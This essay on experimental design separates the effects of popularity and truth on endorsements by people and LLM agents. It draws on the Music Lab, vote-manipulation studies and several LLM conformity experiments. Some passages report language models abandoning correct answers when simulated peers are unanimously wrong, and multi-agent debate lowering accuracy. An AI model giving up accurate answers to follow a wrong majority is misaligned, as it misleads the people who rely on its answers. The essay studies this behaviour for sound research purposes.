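To measure the effect of truth as well as that of popularity, an experimenter needs claims already known to be true or false. The cleanest design takes equal numbers of each, gives a random half of each group a high endorsement count and the other half a low one, and records how often agents endorse them. This is a factorial design, meaning that it covers every combination of the two factors. Suppose it produces these endorsement rates:

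| | Popular | Unpopular | Effect of popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| False claims | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Effect of truth | 0.20 | 0.40 | |

Popularity has a larger average effect here (0.40) than truth (0.30), which is equivalent to agents endorsing a popular falsehood (0.70) more often than an unpopular truth (0.60). The averages don't show that agents distinguish true claims from false ones only half as well when the claims are popular.

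Now suppose nobody assigns the counts, and 80% of popular claims and 20% of unpopular ones are true. Agents that behave as before endorse 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.86 of popular claims and 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.28 of unpopular ones. The raw gap is 0.58, which overstates the effect of popularity by almost half. If popular and unpopular claims are equally common, the raw gap between true and false claims is also too large, at 0.54 instead of 0.30.

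With 100 independent claims in each cell, the standard error of each average effect is about 0.04. Testing whether popularity weakens discernment takes four times as many claims for the same precision. Predicting lock-in requires several levels of popularity, because two levels can't show where a response curve crosses the diagonal.

### Changing the counts that people see

In *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts inverted the apparent popularity of Music Lab's 48 songs in an experiment with 12,207 participants. In-Mind's *Would One Direction be as popular if we got to re-run the world?* describes how they first ran one influence world and one independent world until the ranking seemed stable, then opened two more worlds with the download counts inverted, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. Most songs kept their false popularity, but the very best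 ones eventually recovered. The inversion also weakened the link between appeal and popularity and reduced the total number of downloads.

Unlike random assignment, an inversion gives the highest counts to the least appealing songs. In the example above, if every popular claim were false and every unpopular one true, the raw gap would be only 0.10, far below the real effect of 0.40. An inversion therefore understates the effect of popularity, so any advantage that remains is strong evidence of that effect. The original influence world supplies the missing combinations, which are appealing songs with high counts and unappealing songs with low ones. Songs near the middle of the list barely move, and those ranked 24th and 25th just trade places. The inversion therefore reveals little about songs of middling appeal, whose success had varied most in the original Music Lab.

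*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) assigned popularity at random in a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news site that, according to MIT News, resembled Reddit. An arbitrary up-vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct an arbitrary down-vote. The herding came partly from more people voting and partly from people changing their opinions.

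The experiment assigned the extra vote at random, so good and bad comments were equally common in each group. It therefore measures the equivalent of the 0.40 in the example, but not the equivalent of the 0.30, because nobody labelled the comments true or false. Fact-checking the comments that made checkable claims would have been enough to estimate both effects from the same votes.

### Seeded counts and counts that grow

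In *Exploring the Choice Behavior of Large Language Models*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave unpopular items a head start on a simulated question-and-answer site. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B each browsed a list of questions and chose which to open. One list had 60 questions on subjects from technology to sport, and the other had 36 open questions in science. The site shuffled the list before every choice and cleared the model's context after every visit.

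The models first chose questions without seeing view counts, then with counts that started at zero. Visible counts concentrated every model's choices on fewer questions, but these were mostly ones it already preferred. The rank correlation between a model's choices with and without counts ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. In a third condition, the nine questions that a model had opened least often started with 50 views each, and the rest started with none. Models then opened the nine more often, and a few of those questions became very popular, though most of the original favourites stayed popular.

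Wu and colleagues chart this shift without giving an average, and part of it may be an artefact. A question that comes last in one set of runs has usually had some bad luck, so it would tend to do better in the next set anyway, and a question that nobody opened can't do worse. On the other hand, counts that started at zero had drawn attention toward the favourites, so the nine would have been even less popular without their head start. Chupilkin's experiment with journal articles avoids the problem by boosting a random half of the chosen papers. Neither experiment involves right answers, so both separate popularity from the model's preferences but not from truth.

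In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) chose not to assign popularity to posts. In their simulation of the Chinese microblogging site Weibo, 558 agents running on Qwen-8B saw posts with their current totals of likes and reshares, and could like, repost, quote or just read each one. The researchers varied how many posts an agent saw at once (7, 10, 18 or 33) and whether the prompt described liking or reposting as the usual reaction.

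With the shortest feed and no stated norm, the odds that an agent reacted to a post rose about 102-fold for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of its reaction count. Like the raw gap of 0.58 in the example, this figure doesn't isolate the causal effect of the count, which was 0.40 in the example. An appealing post collects likes early and keeps collecting them even if no agent looks at the total, and older posts have had longer to collect them.

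Peng and colleagues argue that assigning a count disconnects it from the process that produces counts on a real platform. An experimenter can keep the feedback loop by assigning only the first few votes and then letting the totals grow, as Muchnik and colleagues did. This design still identifies what the early votes caused.

The conditions that Peng and colleagues did assign had large effects. Reposts made up less than 2% of reactions when the prompt stated no norm, and 62 to 83%, depending on the length of the feed, when it described reposting as typical. Agents given no norm mostly liked posts and sometimes quoted them, so that prompt wasn't neutral either. Prompt wording therefore matters when interpreting any measured response to popularity. Baumann and Starnini directly assigned the number of contacts who had shared a post, which is a clean manipulation, but their prompt told agents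 to maximise engagement and described each of those contacts as supporting the post. Both phrases may have strengthened the response to the count.

### Right and wrong peers

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, varied whether the popular answer was right. Four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answered again after seeing the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. The peers all gave the right answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split, with three giving the right answer and the other three each giving a different wrong answer.

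Models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when their peers split and 62.9% when the peers were unanimously wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers split and 51.5% when the peers were unanimously right. Compared with split peers, unanimously wrong peers raised the abandonment rate by 47 percentage points, and unanimously right peers raised the correction rate by 19. Qu and colleagues conclude from this difference that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

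Much of this contrast comes from the baseline. In the split condition, the right answer has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one, so the peers already help models keep right answers and correct some wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B abandoned 95.5% of its right answers when its peers were unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong ones when they were unanimously right, so it followed almost any unanimous group. Yet relative to the split condition, wrong peers moved it by 91 points and right peers by only 43.

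Qu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions a model first got wrong are probably also harder. Their data allow a comparison that avoids this problem by using only those questions. When all six peers gave the right answer, about 52% of the model's wrong answers changed to it. When all six agreed on a wrong answer, 57% changed to that, even though it was sometimes the answer the model had already given. The models therefore followed a wrong majority at least as readily as a right one on these questions.

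*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) included a condition with no peers, which Qu and colleagues' main comparison lacks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, agents endorsed false answers 14.2% of the time alone, 9.0% after seeing peers who were all correct, and 32.6% after seeing peers who were all wrong. Wrong peers again had the larger effect in percentage points. But correct peers could lower the rate by at most 14.2 points, while wrong peers could raise it by up to 85.8. Correct peers produced 37% of their maximum possible change and wrong peers 21%, so by this measure the agents were easier to correct than to mislead.

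In another test, Qu and colleagues gave between one and five of the six peers a title such as "team leader". The titled peers all gave one answer and the others all gave the opposing one. Going from one titled peer to five increased movement toward the titled peers' answer by about 30 points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to authority, but the number of peers giving that answer also rose from one to five. The test can't separate the effect of titles from the effect of numbers, but their combined effect was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

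A right answer may also spread because it is more plausible. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) chose a peer's answer according to how probable the model itself considered it. Models changed their answers 48% of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29% when the peer gave its last choice. If the true claims in an experiment are plausible and the false ones are random, the effect of plausibility will look like an effect of truth. To prevent this, experimenters can pair true and false claims that the model considers equally likely when it hasn't seen any peer's answer.

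Qu and colleagues found the same trade-off in remedies for conformity as Hussain and Nielbo. Asking models to reconsider their final answer made them less likely to abandon a right answer when their peers were unanimously wrong (41%, down from 64%), but also less likely to correct a wrong answer when their peers were unanimously right (33%, down from 53%).

### What each of the other controls removes

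The remaining designs rule out particular explanations, such as an item's position, without assigning both popularity and truth. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) examined votes on the non-technical forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question sites. When few answers were visible, the share of votes at each position was almost the same as in an experiment that ordered the answers arbitrarily. In the simulations of *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), ranking by popularity often put the worse of two answers first, even when both started with equal votes. When items are ranked by popularity, an agent that always picks the top one helps the leader as much as an agent that follows the vote count, even if it never reads the count.

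| Control | What it removes | What it leaves open | Earlier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent baseline | The agents' own preferences as the cause of a claim's popularity | Whether those preferences are right | Songs, journal articles |
| Replicate populations | The risk of taking one lucky run for the usual outcome | An error that every population makes | Songs, journal articles |
| Counts without ranking | Position in the list | Whether counts change what agents read or how they judge it | Songs, counts-only condition |
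| Meaningless options | Truth and preference | How agents respond when they have a reason to disagree | The labels "k" and "z" |
| Matched true and false claims | A general tendency to agree | Prior knowledge and differences in plausibility | Dhayalkar's credences, Becker and colleagues' passages |
| Ratings other than truth | A rise in every rating, mistaken for belief | Whether the added belief goes to true or false claims | Repeated posts |
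| Known private signals | Doubt about what an agent should conclude from its evidence | Behaviour when nobody states how reliable the evidence is | The simulated market |

These controls work best together. If every population drifts to the same unpopular song, the replicates agree perfectly, and the drift shows only in a comparison with the independent baseline. If half the populations favour one song and half another, their average may match the baseline, so the influence is visible only in the differences between replicates.

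Several earlier cases fit none of the rows. In Dasaratha and He's model, the theorist can change what is true while holding early popularity fixed, and the factorial design approximates this. Yu and colleagues used invented claims to rule out prior knowledge, but all of the claims were false. The agent teams' logs and the Moltbook data have none of these controls.

### Errors that all the agents share

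On a factual question, an independent baseline may be wrong, and adding agents doesn't correct it if they all make the same mistake. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* notes that repeated calls to one model with the same prompt sample a single distribution, which is why its agents had personas. Even so, its independent world of 1,440 agents is closer to a precise measurement of one model's taste than to 1,440 separate opinions.

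*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) includes results that show how much copies of a model share their errors. GPT-4o-mini answered 74.8% of common-sense questions correctly. If three copies made independent errors, at least two would be right on 84% of the questions. But a vote of three copies that had not communicated was right on only 75.6%.

Copies of a model don't always share errors so completely. On grade-school mathematics, one copy of Llama 3.1 8B was right 76.4% of the time and a vote of three was right 87.6% of the time, about what we would expect if their errors were independent. Voting helps when a model makes random slips in calculation, but not when it has the same misconception each time.

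Mixing models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If forecasters are equally accurate and every pair's errors have a correlation of r, their average is no more accurate than the average of 1/r independent forecasters, however many there are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models. At that correlation, the limit is 1.3 independent forecasters.

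For factual claims, an experimenter therefore needs the baseline to measure what influence changed and an outside answer key to check whether the change made answers more accurate.

Wynn and colleagues had groups of models debate, and compared each group's vote before and after its members exchanged reasons. On the common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points, including groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Without the earlier vote, readers could easily have blamed the final errors on the models' own lack of knowledge.

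### Answers that agents already know

Agents may endorse true claims because they remember them, which is little evidence of how they would judge new ones. Suppose agents know the answer to half the claims in a factorial experiment and always judge those correctly. On the other half, they endorse 90% of popular claims and 10% of unpopular ones, whether or not the claims are true. Overall, the truth effect is 0.50 and the popularity effect is 0.40, so truth appears to matter more. But on the claims the agents don't know, the truth effect is zero and the popularity effect is 0.80.

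Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, reduced this problem by using recent news. They collected 448 claims, 252 false and 196 true, that the fact-checking site Snopes examined between January and June 2025, after the training data of their three models ended. Groups of seven agents that exchanged judgements over several rounds were still right 67 to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the setup, whereas always answering "false" would have scored 56%. General knowledge probably helped, as did the background profile that came with each claim.

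News becomes less useful as a control over time, because a model trained later may have read the fact-checks and an agent with web search can find them. Invented facts and newly generated songs stay useful for longer, but agents have nothing to check claims about them against, so popularity will tend to have its greatest effect. An experimenter can address this by giving each agent private evidence of known reliability about an invented fact, as the market experiment did for its imaginary asset. An experimenter can also first question each agent alone about every claim, then report the results for known and unknown claims separately.

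### When a count is good evidence

Following the crowd can be the right thing to do. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* gives the example of a visitor to an unfamiliar city who picks a busy restaurant, assuming the other diners know more. In the opening example, where 80% of popular claims and 20% of unpopular ones were true, an agent with no other evidence should have thought a popular claim four times as likely to be true as false.

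Random assignment removes the count's information about which answer is correct, but the agents don't know that. Six peers who agree on an answer would be strong evidence if they had worked independently and were usually right. A model that gives up its own answer in Qu and colleagues' experiment may therefore be reasoning well from evidence that the experimenters made up. The popularity effect in a factorial experiment measures how far agents follow a count, but judging whether they follow it too much or too little requires a separate standard.

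Bayes' rule can determine whether an agent should follow its peers when the reliabilities are known. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false at the outset. An agent has private evidence against it that is right 70% of the time, and sees three peers endorse it, each of whom is right 60% of the time. If the peers judged independently, the odds that the claim is true are 1.5³ × 3/7, or about 1.4 to 1, so the agent should endorse it. If two of them copied the third, the odds are 1.5 × 3/7, or about 0.6 to 1, so the agent should not endorse it.

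An experiment can show agents the same three endorsements of a claim, presented as either independent or copied, and compare their choices. Agents that treat the count as evidence will endorse the claim when the endorsements are independent and reject it when they are copied. Agents that follow popularity itself will endorse it in both cases. Testing both true and false claims with each kind of endorsement would also show whether agents that discount copied endorsements still accept independent ones when they are right.
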